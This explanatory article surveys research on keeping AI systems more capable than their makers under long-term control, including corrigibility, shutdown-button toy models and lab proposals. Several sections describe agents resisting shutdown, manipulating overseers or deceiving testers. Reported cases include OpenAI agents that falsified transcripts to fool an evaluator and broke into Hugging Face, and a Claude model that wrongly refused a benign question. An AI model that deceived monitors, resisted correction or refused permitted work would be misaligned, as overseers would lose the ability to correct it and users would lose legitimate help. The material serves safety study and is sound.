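# Long-term control of systems more intelligent than their designers, and why toy models have not solved it

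## What control of a more capable system means, and what a toy model can show

Long-term control of AI systems more capable than their designers is a problem in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI from causing serious harm. The problem is how people could keep authority for many years over machines that out-think them, while those machines change and build further machines. The problem is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In a 1951 radio address, Alan Turing imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes the remark at the start of a mathematical study of whether such a machine would let people switch it off.

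Much of the research since then has used very small mathematical models, often with one machine, one person and one button. These models are far simpler than any real system, and explaining why researchers use them requires a few definitions.

### Control and good aims

Control here means people's lasting ability to stop, correct or redirect a system, including any systems it builds. A machine that obeys today but has copied itself to computers nobody is watching is not under control in this sense. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, point out that cutting the power may be dangerous if the system runs an electricity network, and useless if it has handed its work to other agents. (An agent is anything that chooses actions to pursue a goal.) Ideally, they write, a system that shuts down stops influencing the world and hands control back responsibly.

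An agent that tolerates or assists outside correction is usually called "corrigible". *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets four conditions for such an agent. It must at least tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least report the fault. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or creates new systems, so any agents it creates must also be corrigible. Researchers still use this definition, including the condition on new systems. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on how civilian authorities might lose control of AI, cites it and argues that a limited set of tests on individual agents cannot guarantee that people can correct the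 whole system those agents make up.

A system with good aims may still need control, because the system and the person can have different information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with exact information about what someone wants can still choose a course that the person knows to be disastrous if the robot lacks one key fact about the world.

Carey and Everitt give the distinction an exact form. Their example is a future chatbot that its makers trained to keep a user talking for as long as possible. The chatbot can influence whether the user asks it to shut down, and it can then comply or open a new chat window. Write H = 0 for the user's request to shut down and S = 0 for the event that the chatbot, along with any agents it has created, really is off. The chatbot is obedient if

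P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1,

where "do" means that the modeller sets the request by hand, whatever would otherwise have led up to it. Obedience is thus a claim about every situation in which the request might come, including those that never arise.

Shutdown alignment, the paper's formal version of good aims in this setting, is a different property. A system has it if it shuts down whenever continuing would leave the user worse off than stopping, judged by what the user could observe at the time. In the paper's example, a chatbot can qualify by manipulating the user and then doing the opposite of what the user says, as long as this gets it switched off whenever the user's real interests require it.

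Carey and Everitt separate the two by testing whether the agent would still obey if people changed their minds. If the user comes to want only to be obeyed, the manipulating chatbot gives the user an expected value of −1, whereas switching it off would have given 0. An obedient chatbot passes the test if its user is "vigilant", meaning that the user asks for shutdown whenever it is needed. Carey and Everitt prove that a chatbot passes for every change of mind that leaves the user's vigilance intact only if the chatbot is obedient and the user is vigilant. This requires constant supervision, which they admit may be impractical.

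People might also keep control by force, with locked rooms and restricted networks. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) distinguishes capability control, which limits what a system can do, from motivational control, which shapes its aims. Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build a system that wants to resist its makers but cannot, since an agent cleverer than its makers may find a way around limits they thought were solid. This is why many more of the formal models are about incentives than about containment.

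### Utility, expected utility and a coffee robot

A utility function assigns each outcome a number that represents how much the agent wants it. The numbers only express comparisons between outcomes, so doubling all of them changes nothing. The entry *utility function* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, explains that utility measures how strongly an agent wants something, such as chocolate ice cream, and is not a separate thing that the agent wants. It adds that the idea is unrelated to utilitarianism, the moral philosophy.

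Agents seldom know for certain what will follow from an action. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability, and an expected-utility maximiser picks the action with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* treats this rule as an account of how people should choose, and distinguishes it from the claim that they do choose this way. Likewise, an account of how a machine should choose does not establish that it chooses that way.

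Suppose a robot works a shift of ten turns and can deliver one coffee per turn, earning one point each time. After the fifth turn, a person may switch it off for the rest of the shift, and the robot puts the chance of that at 40 per cent. It earns five points for certain and five more with probability 0.6, so its expected total is 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 8. If it can instead use one of its first five turns to disable the off switch, it delivers coffee in the other nine turns and earns nine points for certain. An expected-utility maximiser therefore disables the switch.

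If the chance of interruption is p, leaving the switch alone is worth 10 − 5p points and disabling it is worth 9.

| Chance that someone switches the robot off halfway | Expected points if it leaves the switch alone | Expected points if it disables the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 9 |
| 10% | 9.5 | 9 |
| 20% | 9 | 9 |
| 40% | 8 | 9 |
| 80% | 6 | 9 |

Below 20 per cent the robot leaves the switch alone, but only because it would lose more points by tampering than it would gain. If tampering were quicker, or the second half of the shift had more turns, a robot with the same goal would tamper with the switch. The calculation includes no fear of death. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point in a line Conitzer quotes, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and he expects it to hold for nearly any definite objective. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that very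 different goals lead to the same intermediate aims. Designers could award the robot points for being off, but if they award too many, it has a reason to get itself switched off. Attempts to strike that balance go back to 2010.

Making the goal modest doesn't help much either. *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) uses the example of the enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia*, whose only job is to fill one cauldron. If the broom maximises the probability that the cauldron is full, then even when it is 99.9 per cent sure, it will keep using any spare resources to raise that probability slightly, perhaps by fetching more water in case of a leak.

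The robot's shift is also a small Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. It consists of a set of states, the actions available to the agent in each state, the probability of each next state, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that those probabilities are assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. For the robot, a state specifies which turn it is, whether the robot is running, and whether the switch works.

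We can solve such a process by working backwards. At the start of the sixth turn, a running robot can still earn five points, and a robot that is off can earn none. Just before the halfway mark, then, a robot with a working switch can expect to earn 0.6 × 5 = 3 more points, and a robot with a disabled switch can expect 5. Disabling the switch therefore adds two expected points but means making one fewer delivery. Learning programs reach similar answers by trial and error, in processes with far too many states to work through by hand.

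### What a toy model leaves out

The coffee robot is a toy model, a small, fully specified model that leaves out practical difficulties to isolate one conceptual difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* describes toy models as extremely simplified and strongly distorted. Its examples from other sciences include classic models of predators and prey and of how neighbourhoods segregate. Toy models usually predict badly, and scientists build them for other purposes, such as showing that something is possible in principle.

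Real designers have limited computing power, messy data and goals they can state only vaguely. A toy model removes these difficulties. *Unbounded analysis*, a reference entry on the method, lists other simplifications common in such models: the agent knows its surroundings perfectly, can simulate them in full, acts in turns while the world is paused, and is separate from the world except for what it senses and does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player puzzle that economists use to represent many real conflicts. Soares and colleagues say they do not expect to attach the shutdown buttons in their model to real agents.

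The case for working this way rests largely on the history of computer chess, which *unbounded analysis* recounts. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no arrangement of wheels and gears could play chess, because no move follows by necessity from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching through every legal line of play. No physical computer could finish that search, and no machine beat the world champion until 1997. But Shannon knew what work a chess program has to do. Poe lacked the idea of a search tree, so faster gears would not have helped him.

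The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that works on the theory of AI safety, chose its problems on this principle, looking for things that nobody could do even if the task were much easier. *MIRI's Approach* gives the example of a computer the size of Jupiter with the goal of making as much diamond as possible. Known brute-force methods could not pursue this goal even with that much computing power. They can maximise a score supplied from outside, but they treat each hypothesis about the world as a black box, so they cannot count the carbon atoms in a predicted future.

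The same reasoning applies to the shutdown problem, which is to design a competent agent that shuts down when told to and tries neither to prevent nor to cause the order. Soares and colleagues let the designer choose any utility function, but still found none that met all their requirements. The obstacle is conceptual, because their model already assumed the data and computing power that better engineering could provide.

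That inference is limited, because a few researchers' failure to find a solution is much weaker evidence than a proof that none exists. The missing concept also need not be a better goal, since Soares and colleagues suggest that a solution may mean giving up utility maximisation altogether. *Unbounded analysis* also concedes that a difficulty can be an artefact of the set-up and would disappear under another kind of reasoning.

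If some agent in the model meets every condition, then the conditions are consistent under that model's assumptions, and the aim is coherent. This does not show that anyone could build the agent. *unbounded analysis* describes two ways in which such a success can be hollow. The modeller may have simplified away the part that was confusing, or that part may remain inside a term that nobody can compute. An example of the second would be a chess program, written before Shannon, that picks the move with the greatest "ideal goodness" but leaves the goodness undefined.

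### Three questions to ask of a model

Carey and Everitt offer an algorithm that provably yields an agent people can shut down, if any such agent is possible in the situation. One of its inputs is the probability that the user is vigilant, and computing that requires the user's true utility function. Anyone who had that function could build an agent to maximise it, and would have much less need to give the agent instructions. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and look to methods that might approximate the missing inputs. Soares and colleagues also assume a utility function that describes safe shutdown, and call the assumption unrealistic. These proofs are valid, but the difficulty remains in their assumptions, so a reader has to check what each proof takes as given.

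Toy models of shutdown are usually judged against the five requirements that Soares and colleagues listed in 2015. It helps to check each requirement separately, because an agent that never touches its own shutdown button may still build a successor without one. Some models are not relevant to these requirements at all. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* states that its worked model of permission checks has no bearing on corrigibility, because no agent in the model can shut down.

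*Could a toy model's assumptions hold for a trained system?* Physicists who begin with a frictionless surface can add friction later, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some distortions cannot be removed without wrecking the model. The assumption to check in this field is that designers write the agent's goal and the agent then pursues it. Developers train language models on examples and feedback, and a written instruction is only one influence on the output. Conitzer warns that training may produce a system that seems to pursue the right objective wherever its makers test it but does something else elsewhere. The system may also contain no utility function. The *utility function* entry observes that the same choices can fit more than one such function, and that the agent may not represent any of them.

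A trained coffee robot might lack the preference for nine points over eight that leads the toy robot to disable its switch, but it might also lack whatever preference its designers had proved would make it leave the switch alone.

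## From 1960: the argument that control differs in kind from fairness and reliability

For about fifty years before the first toy models of a shutdown button, people argued in ordinary prose that a capable enough machine would have reasons to resist correction whatever its goal. They also argued that the methods that make a lending program fair or a camera reliable would not prevent that resistance.

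### From Wiener to Russell

Turing's plan of cutting the power at the right moment works only if people recognise that moment. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), doubted that they would. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he observed that a machine may finish a task long before anyone understands how it did so, so that human criticism comes too late to be useful. He compared the overseer to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he cannot sense where his limbs are. He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

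Speed alone can produce these failures, even if the factory's controller is not clever. Wiener's other argument was about intelligence. Draughts programs of the day could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. People want a servant to be both capable and obedient, he wrote, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", and he supposed that many Greek philosophers enslaved in Rome came to dominate their masters. The analogy is weak because the philosophers had purposes of their own before they were enslaved, and it does not explain why a machine would have any.

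I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, considered machines that design their own successors. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Those activities include designing machines, so it could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Any control that people had over the first machine would then have to carry over to machines that no person designed. Good thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo notes that people who quote the sentence often leave out the condition. The condition is odd because people would have to trust the machine's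 advice on how to control it.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro supplied the reason that Wiener's analogy lacked. He argued that a system with a harmless goal may still do harm, because nearly any goal gives a system reason to improve itself, acquire resources and protect itself and its goal from interference. An agent whose goal is to win chess games will expect to win fewer if someone rewrites that goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change. It also has a reason to copy itself to distant computers. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and defined them as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", a qualification that critics of the argument often overlook.

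The philosopher Nick Bostrom split the argument into two claims in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). One is that almost any final goal can go with almost any level of intelligence, so intelligence alone does not ensure decent aims. The other is instrumental convergence, the thesis that the coffee robot illustrates. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) explained why testing might fail. A system with bad aims has a reason to behave well while it is weak, since its makers would otherwise correct it, and that reason disappears once it is strong enough to resist them. Bostrom called this the "treacherous turn".

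In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell argued that his own field had defined success wrongly. AI researchers had set out to build machines that achieve whatever objective people give them. If the objective leaves out something people care about, the machine will sacrifice it whenever doing so helps achieve the objective. A more capable machine will do this more thoroughly, so improving the machine makes the problem worse, which is not true of improving a bridge or a vaccine. Russell proposed instead building machines that are unsure what people want.

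### Instrumental convergence as a chain of premises

The philosopher David Thorstad has set out the argument in a form that makes it easier to attack. In the version that Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives, slightly shortened here, it runs:

1. For a wide range of final goals and situations, an agent would improve its chances of achieving its goal by preserving itself.
2. Therefore, across that range, agents are likely to pursue self-preservation.
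3. Therefore, across that range, agents are likely to avoid shutdown.

Few people dispute premise 1. Thorstad objects to the step from premise 1 to premise 2, because an agent may have many goals. Self-preservation can serve one of them and conflict with another, such as respect for what people prefer. Nobody can infer from premise 1 what an agent is likely to do without knowing its goals and how it weighs them.

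The coffee robot makes the point in numbers. Its ten-turn shift is worth 10 − 5p points if it leaves the off switch alone, where p is the chance of a halt midway, and 9 if it disables the switch. Suppose that it also respects people's authority over the switch, so that tampering costs it w points. Disabling the switch is now worth 9 − w, and the robot tampers only if

w < 5p − 1.

When p is 40 per cent, any weight above one point keeps the robot away from the switch. Staying on would still help it make coffee, so premise 1 holds, but the robot does not try to stay on.

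The designers would have to get both the size of the penalty and the actions it covers right. On a shift of 100 turns, with the same 40 per cent chance of a halt at the midpoint, the robot's expected score is 80 points if it leaves the switch alone and 99 if it disables it. The penalty would therefore have to exceed 19 points, whereas two were ample on the short shift. It also covers only tampering, so the robot would lose no points for talking the person out of pressing the switch.

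Thorstad also objects that the conclusion is too weak for its usual purpose. People use the argument to explain why a machine on course to destroy humanity would resist being switched off, so the conclusion has to hold in that situation. But many goals would be harder to achieve in such a catastrophe. A robot that serves coffee, for example, needs customers. To reach the stronger conclusion, a defender must assume either that the agent gives no weight to human welfare and preferences or that its other goals often outweigh the catastrophe. Thorstad thinks either assumption needs its own argument.

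In *Instrumental Divergence* (2025), J. Dmitri Gallow asked how much convergence there would be if an agent's desires were random. He found that a rational agent would still tend to leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and keep more options open. He found no such bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concluded that these tendencies at best weakly support Bostrom's expectation of catastrophe. Earlier theorems about power-seeking address a similar question.

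Premises 1 to 3 do not require a machine to have a motive to dominate. The coffee robot, for example, disables its switch so that it can get the coffee. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues more broadly that scenarios of AI catastrophe confuse intelligence with a motive to dominate. This criticism applies to some science fiction, but not to these premises. Pinker (2026) returns to his scepticism about AI catastrophe in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*

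Thorstad's objections are harder to answer, and the best reply concedes that some sets of goals make an agent safe to switch off. Omohundro claimed only that drives appear unless something counteracts them, and a heavy weight on people's wishes would counteract them. The remaining disagreement is about how likely ordinary training is to produce such goals. Random desires are a poor guide to that, because developers select systems that finish tasks and that people like. It is far from obvious whether selecting for both makes such goals more or less likely.

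Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, believes it pushes the wrong way. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he called instrumental convergence "basically the right story" and described it as little more than planning. Planning means finding intermediate goals that serve a distant one and working on them effectively, and AI companies train their models hard to do this. Irving said it was unclear whether a model would choose a large-scale disaster, but he saw no natural point at which the tendency would stop. This supports premise 2 for agents that plan well, but leaves open Thorstad's question about the weight of their other goals.

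### Four differences from ordinary failures

If some capable agents would resist correction, why would the methods engineers already use to handle failing systems not be enough? Three systems illustrate the question: a bank's lending model that turns down too many applicants from one ethnic group, an image classifier that sometimes mistakes a lorry for open sky, and an agent more capable than its makers that runs long projects with access to computers and money.

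| | Biased lending model | Unreliable image classifier | Agent abler than its makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the overseer tell good output from bad? | Partly, from records of decisions and repayments | Usually, by looking at the picture | Only where an independent check exists |
| Can the system act on the process that corrects it? | Its decisions affect later data, but it does not plan | No | Yes, if it plans and has the access |
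| Can people repair a failure and try again? | Usually, though some borrowers suffer lasting harm | Usually, though an accident may kill | Only while they can still stop it |
| Do tests predict behaviour once it has more power? | Fairly well, while applicants stay similar | Fairly well, while pictures stay similar | Nobody knows |

Overseers can judge output to varying degrees. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and people disagree about which statistical measure of fairness to use, so auditors can already only partly judge its decisions. But the consequences change sharply once judges can no longer tell good work from bad, because developers train models on those judgements, and the training then rewards whatever looks good to the judges. Irving calls the passage beyond human ability a "phase shift" and points out that all the evidence of tolerable behaviour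 so far comes from models that are still worse than people in many ways.

#### A proof that nobody needs to read

People can sometimes trust work that they cannot follow. In November 2026 an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. People could accept the proof without following the whole argument because a computer could verify each step.

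The check works because mathematicians can state the hypothesis in a few lines and inspect those lines themselves. The rules for a valid step are also fixed in advance, and a fairly small program can apply them without analyzing the proof's strategy. The check therefore works no matter how much more intelligent the prover is than the checker.

No such checker exists for the claim that a plan is safe. If an agent proposed a new way to run a country's electricity grid, someone would have to define "safe" exactly and supply true premises about turbines, weather, saboteurs and how millions of people would respond. A proof-checking program could confirm that the conclusion followed from the premises, but not that the premises were true of the grid. Engineers prove narrower properties, for example that a piece of code meets its specification, and more of an agent's work may become checkable this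 way. Researchers also hope to use AI systems to help people judge other AI systems. Irving said in the interview that nobody can yet write down a proof that this would work reliably, even in a toy setting.

#### Systems that respond to their overseers

The lending model does affect its own correction in one respect. The bank collects repayment records only from people it lends to, so the model's rejections distort the data engineers use to build the next version. But the model does not select applicants for that effect. Choosing actions for their predicted effect on overseers is the best candidate for a difference in kind, and it depends more on planning and access than on intelligence. A mediocre agent might pose this problem if it could predict its supervisor well enough, while a chess engine that no person can beat does not.

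In July 2026, during a security evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that the agents had coordinated to cheat on tasks that had no legitimate solution. Some agents expected an automated evaluator to inspect their logs, so they falsified the transcripts of their work. They were tampering with the process meant to judge them. The danger was limited, however, because the agents were still trying to complete a task people had assigned and OpenAI could still shut them down, according to Fortune (2026).

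The size of a loss is a matter of degree, but the possibility of repair depends heavily on whether people can still correct the system. A faulty classifier in a car can kill someone, and the manufacturer can then recall the cars and build a better classifier. If a failure takes away people's power to correct the system, nobody can do the equivalent. Wiener saw the difficulty in the case of war. Nobody could train a machine to conduct a "push-button war" on experience of real ones, because enough of that experience would probably wipe out humanity first. The machine would have to learn from war games, and if their rules for victory differed from what the country wanted, it might win on points while sacrificing national survival.

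Whether control would fail all at once is disputed. Engineers could learn from a long run of partial failures like the one in July, but MIRI warns in *The Problem* (2024) that the run may be short, since AI has often spent little time near human level before passing it. Its example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that went from no knowledge of the board game Go to playing better than any person within three days. However, Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and MIRI itself expects weaker general systems to have a strange mixture of abilities above and below human level, which would give overseers some warning.

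The last of the four points is testing. The classifier has a familiar problem with this, since it performs well on pictures like those in its training set and badly on new kinds of pictures. Irving gave 80,000 Hours another example from around 2022, when he worked on a DeepMind chatbot called Sparrow. His team had trained it to answer factual questions without racism, and it did so fairly well. When they also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. His interviewer, Tom Reed, suggested that more capable models would not make such a mistake. Irving answered that a recent Claude model had just refused to discuss his rental contract, apparently because it misclassified the question as a cyberattack. He accepted that better models may generalise better, but thought companies were relying on this too much.

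Failures like these differ from the classifier's only in degree. Bostrom's treacherous turn differs in kind, because the test result depends on what the system expects the testers to do. A lending model does not treat applicants better because an auditor is watching. Machines can behave differently under test when people design them to. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and reduced the car's emissions during it. Investigators could look for the people responsible and the code they had written. If training produced the same behaviour in an AI agent, its developers might not know to look for it.

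### Present harms, normal technology and easy control

Some critics object more to the attention the argument gets than to its logic. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticises technology "prophets" who portray godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people able to protect humanity from it. Others add that biased lending, surveillance and unreliable medical software already hurt people, and that these harms have the same causes as the imagined harms of superintelligence. A bank whose scoring model outsiders cannot inspect and a laboratory that releases an agent it does not understand face similar commercial pressures and similarly weak scrutiny.

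Much of this is right. Wiener's bottle factory and the biased lender both optimize a measurable stand-in for what their owners want, and outside audits would help with both present and future systems. But problems with the same cause can need different solutions. A bank can make its lending model fair without learning anything about how to supervise an agent whose plans nobody can evaluate. Even if present harms are more urgent, that does not show whether the later problem is of the same type.

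In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity, which took decades to change factories because owners had to reorganise work around it. They expect laws and institutions to adapt over a similar period, and they reject the picture of AI as a rival that people must contain. They also distinguish capability from power, arguing that a system has only the power that people and institutions let it have. Many ordinary means of control, such as audits, monitoring, restricted access and fail-safes, lie between approving every action and trusting the machine completely.

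This is a strong objection to any argument that AI will escape our control simply because it is cleverer than us. It is weaker for the laboratory that builds the AI, the one workplace where AI does not have to wait for the rest of the economy. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. That is far shorter than the decades factories took to adapt to electric motors. People could still decide to withhold power from such systems, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but competition gives each company a reason not to.

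Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope dispute the technical claim in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023). They argue that most people turn out reasonably well even though parents and employers can't see inside their heads, and that AI developers have far more influence over a model. Developers can read and alter every number in a neural network, run it through the same situation thousands of times and adjust it whenever it does something they dislike. Belrose and Pope also expect a model to learn human values early, because those values appear throughout its training data, and they put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about one per cent.

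Their comparison with people is fair, but its weak point is the phrase "whenever it does something they dislike". Developers can correct only what they recognise as bad, and they can read every number in a network without understanding what the numbers do. If good values form early and persist, though, developers would not need to catch every later error. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he had argued about this at a blackboard in 2018 or 2019 with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, when both worked at OpenAI. Amodei thought that if developers trained a model on good behaviour and then scaled it up, the good behaviour would generalise. Irving expected a jump at superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) and did not know how a model would behave after it. Models since then have behaved tolerably, which counts somewhat in Amodei's favour, but none has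 yet reached superintelligence.

### What laboratories and researchers say now

The companies building these systems do not claim to have solved the problem. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks* reported in November 2025 that OpenAI wanted nobody to deploy superintelligent systems without "robust methods to align and control them". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman went further and proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a laboratory would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold.

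Altman and Brockman distinguished control from good aims. They wrote that even if developers built a perfectly aligned system, one whose aims matched what people intended, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). On this view, aligning a system would not by itself let anyone check or redirect it afterwards.

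The proposal gives little practical detail. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that it does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure of capability. Faisal notes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. Perplexity also does not measure control. The proposed test for the first threshold would, because it would check whether people can still monitor what the models do. Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education technology, read the two principles as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

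Companies benefit from talking up the power of their products, so readers may discount such statements. Actions that set a company back are better evidence. Constantin reports that, by OpenAI's account, the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped its test environment, and lost competitive ground as a result. According to Landymore, Amodei announced on the same day as the OpenAI proposal that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Both companies evidently think their current methods lack something, but a pause of some weeks does not show that they know what it is.

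Irving described the common plan by which the companies hope to manage anyway. They train a model to have a good character, use models to help supervise other models as both get stronger, and monitor closely for bad behaviour so that they can train away any they catch. He told 80,000 Hours that this could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will.

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an October essay in *TIME*, Irving (2026) put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent and called for an immediate pause in development. He did not claim the figure was precise. It reflects several basic disagreements that he does not expect anyone to resolve until it is too late to change course. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of the essay, lists the four skills he thinks a system would need: hacking, persuasion, hiding its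 thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other agents. Irving regards these as very close to skills that companies deliberately train for.

MIRI is even more pessimistic and expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. Such estimates can vary widely even when they come from the same person. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, as telling governments that a 10 per cent chance of extinction within twenty years would be a reasonable figure, but also as putting the existential threat above 50 per cent. These figures are informed judgements rather than measurements, and they cannot establish how hard control is.

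Irving also co-founded Resolution, a research organisation that looks for a different kind of evidence. Since nobody has a superintelligent system to experiment on, he sees three substitutes: the strongest models available, small experiments that reproduce one expected obstacle, and mathematical models of how such a system might behave.

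## From 2010: making an agent indifferent to its shutdown button

The coffee robot disables its off switch because it expects to earn more points by staying on. Designers could remove that reason by crediting the robot, whenever someone switches it off, with exactly the points it would otherwise have earned. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out a version of this idea in 2010. According to *Utility indifference*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, his was the first technical proposal for solving any part of corrigibility.

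### Armstrong's detonator

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person sitting with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint of betrayal. The explosives give little protection by themselves, because an AI that plans to turn on people will first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. But if the AI valued being blown up exactly as much as a successful betrayal, seizing the detonator would add steps that could go wrong and gain the AI nothing, so it would most likely leave the detonator alone.

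Armstrong wanted a method for utility functions too complicated for people to understand. Designers who knew how much the AI valued betrayal could set the two values equal by hand, but if they could identify betrayal in its utility function, they would do better to give betrayal a very low score.

His method ties the explosives to a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, with outcomes 1 and 0. Outcome 1 very probably sets off the explosives. Take all the possible worlds that share the same history up to the measurement. Let U₁ be the agent's expected utility across those with outcome 1, and U₀ its expected utility across those with outcome 0. The new utility function v leaves the outcome-0 worlds as they were and changes the others to

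v(world) = u(world) − U₁ + U₀.

If the agent expects 100 points when the explosives do not detonate and 2 when they do, the utility function adds 98 points to every world in the second group. This gives the two groups the same expected utility and keeps the ranking of worlds within each group the same. Armstrong proved that, before the measurement, an agent with this utility function makes the same decisions whatever the probability of outcome 1. He preferred a quantum measurement because an agent that could predict the outcome would have to average over an impossible group of worlds, which means dividing zero by zero.

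He thought an agent that rewrites its own utility function would probably keep the adjustment, but nothing guarantees it. The agent might also raise the value of betrayal in worlds where the measurement never takes place. Keeping such an agent indifferent would take "great care".

### Two actions, a button and five requirements

Armstrong also co-wrote the 2015 paper in which Soares and colleagues replaced the measurement with a button that people choose to press. MIRI's *New paper*, a notice from October 2014, announced the work as the start of a new problem area. The researchers considered adding penalties for deceiving people or blocking the button, but rejected this because the agent would still have a reason to look for ways around the penalties. They compared the approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

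Their model has three steps. The agent takes a first action, a₁. The programmers then press the button or don't, and the agent makes an observation, o, from which it learns whether they pressed. Finally, the agent takes a second action, a₂. The first action can change the probability of a press, and the agent knows by how much. It maximises the expected value of a utility function U(a₁, o, a₂) by working backwards from the second action, as the coffee robot did from its sixth turn.

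The designer has two functions from which to build U. The task utility, U_N, is the programmers' first attempt to state what they want done, and it may contain mistakes. The shutdown utility, U_S, scores how well the agent has shut down. The shutdown problem, in this model, is to combine them so that U meets five requirements:

1. If someone presses the button, U gives the agent reason to shut down.
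2. U gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. U gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. U gives the agent reason to build sub-agents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

### Why a fixed payoff fails

The simplest combination uses U_N when nobody presses the button and U_S when somebody does. If c is the payoff the agent receives by shutting down after a press, the agent will give up utility to prevent a press when c is too low (Theorem 1 of the paper) and to cause one when c is too high (Theorem 2).

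Suppose the agent has three possible first actions. The default is worth 10 if nobody presses, and leaves a 0.5 chance of a press. Soothing the programmers takes some effort, so it is worth only 9, but it cuts the chance to 0.1. Alarming them is also worth 9 and raises the chance to 0.9. The expected utilities are

default: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c = 5 + 0.5c

soothe: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c = 8.1 + 0.1c

alarm: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c = 0.9 + 0.9c.

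Soothing beats the default when c is below 7.75 (3.1 > 0.4c), and alarming beats it when c is above 10.25 (0.4c > 4.1).

| Payoff for shutting down | Default | Soothe | Alarm | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 8.6 | 5.4 | Prevents the press |
| 9 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 9.0 | Default |
| 12 | 11.0 | 9.3 | 11.7 | Causes the press |

Setting the payoff for shutdown too high may be the more dangerous mistake, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might do something harmful so that the programmers press it.

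The safe range for the payoff, 7.75 to 10.25, is that wide only because the agent loses a full point by manipulating. If soothing and alarming were each worth 9.99, the range would run from 9.9775 to 10.0025. As the agent loses less by manipulating, the range narrows toward 10, the value of the task. Designers seldom know that value in advance, and it can change while the agent works. For example, an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins a lottery has much to lose if the button is pressed.

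### Deriving the correction term

Soares and colleagues therefore adapted Armstrong's method so that the agent works out the right payoff itself. Their combined utility function is

U = U_N if nobody presses, and U = U_S + f(a₁) if somebody does.

The correction term f has to make both cases equally attractive after every possible first action:

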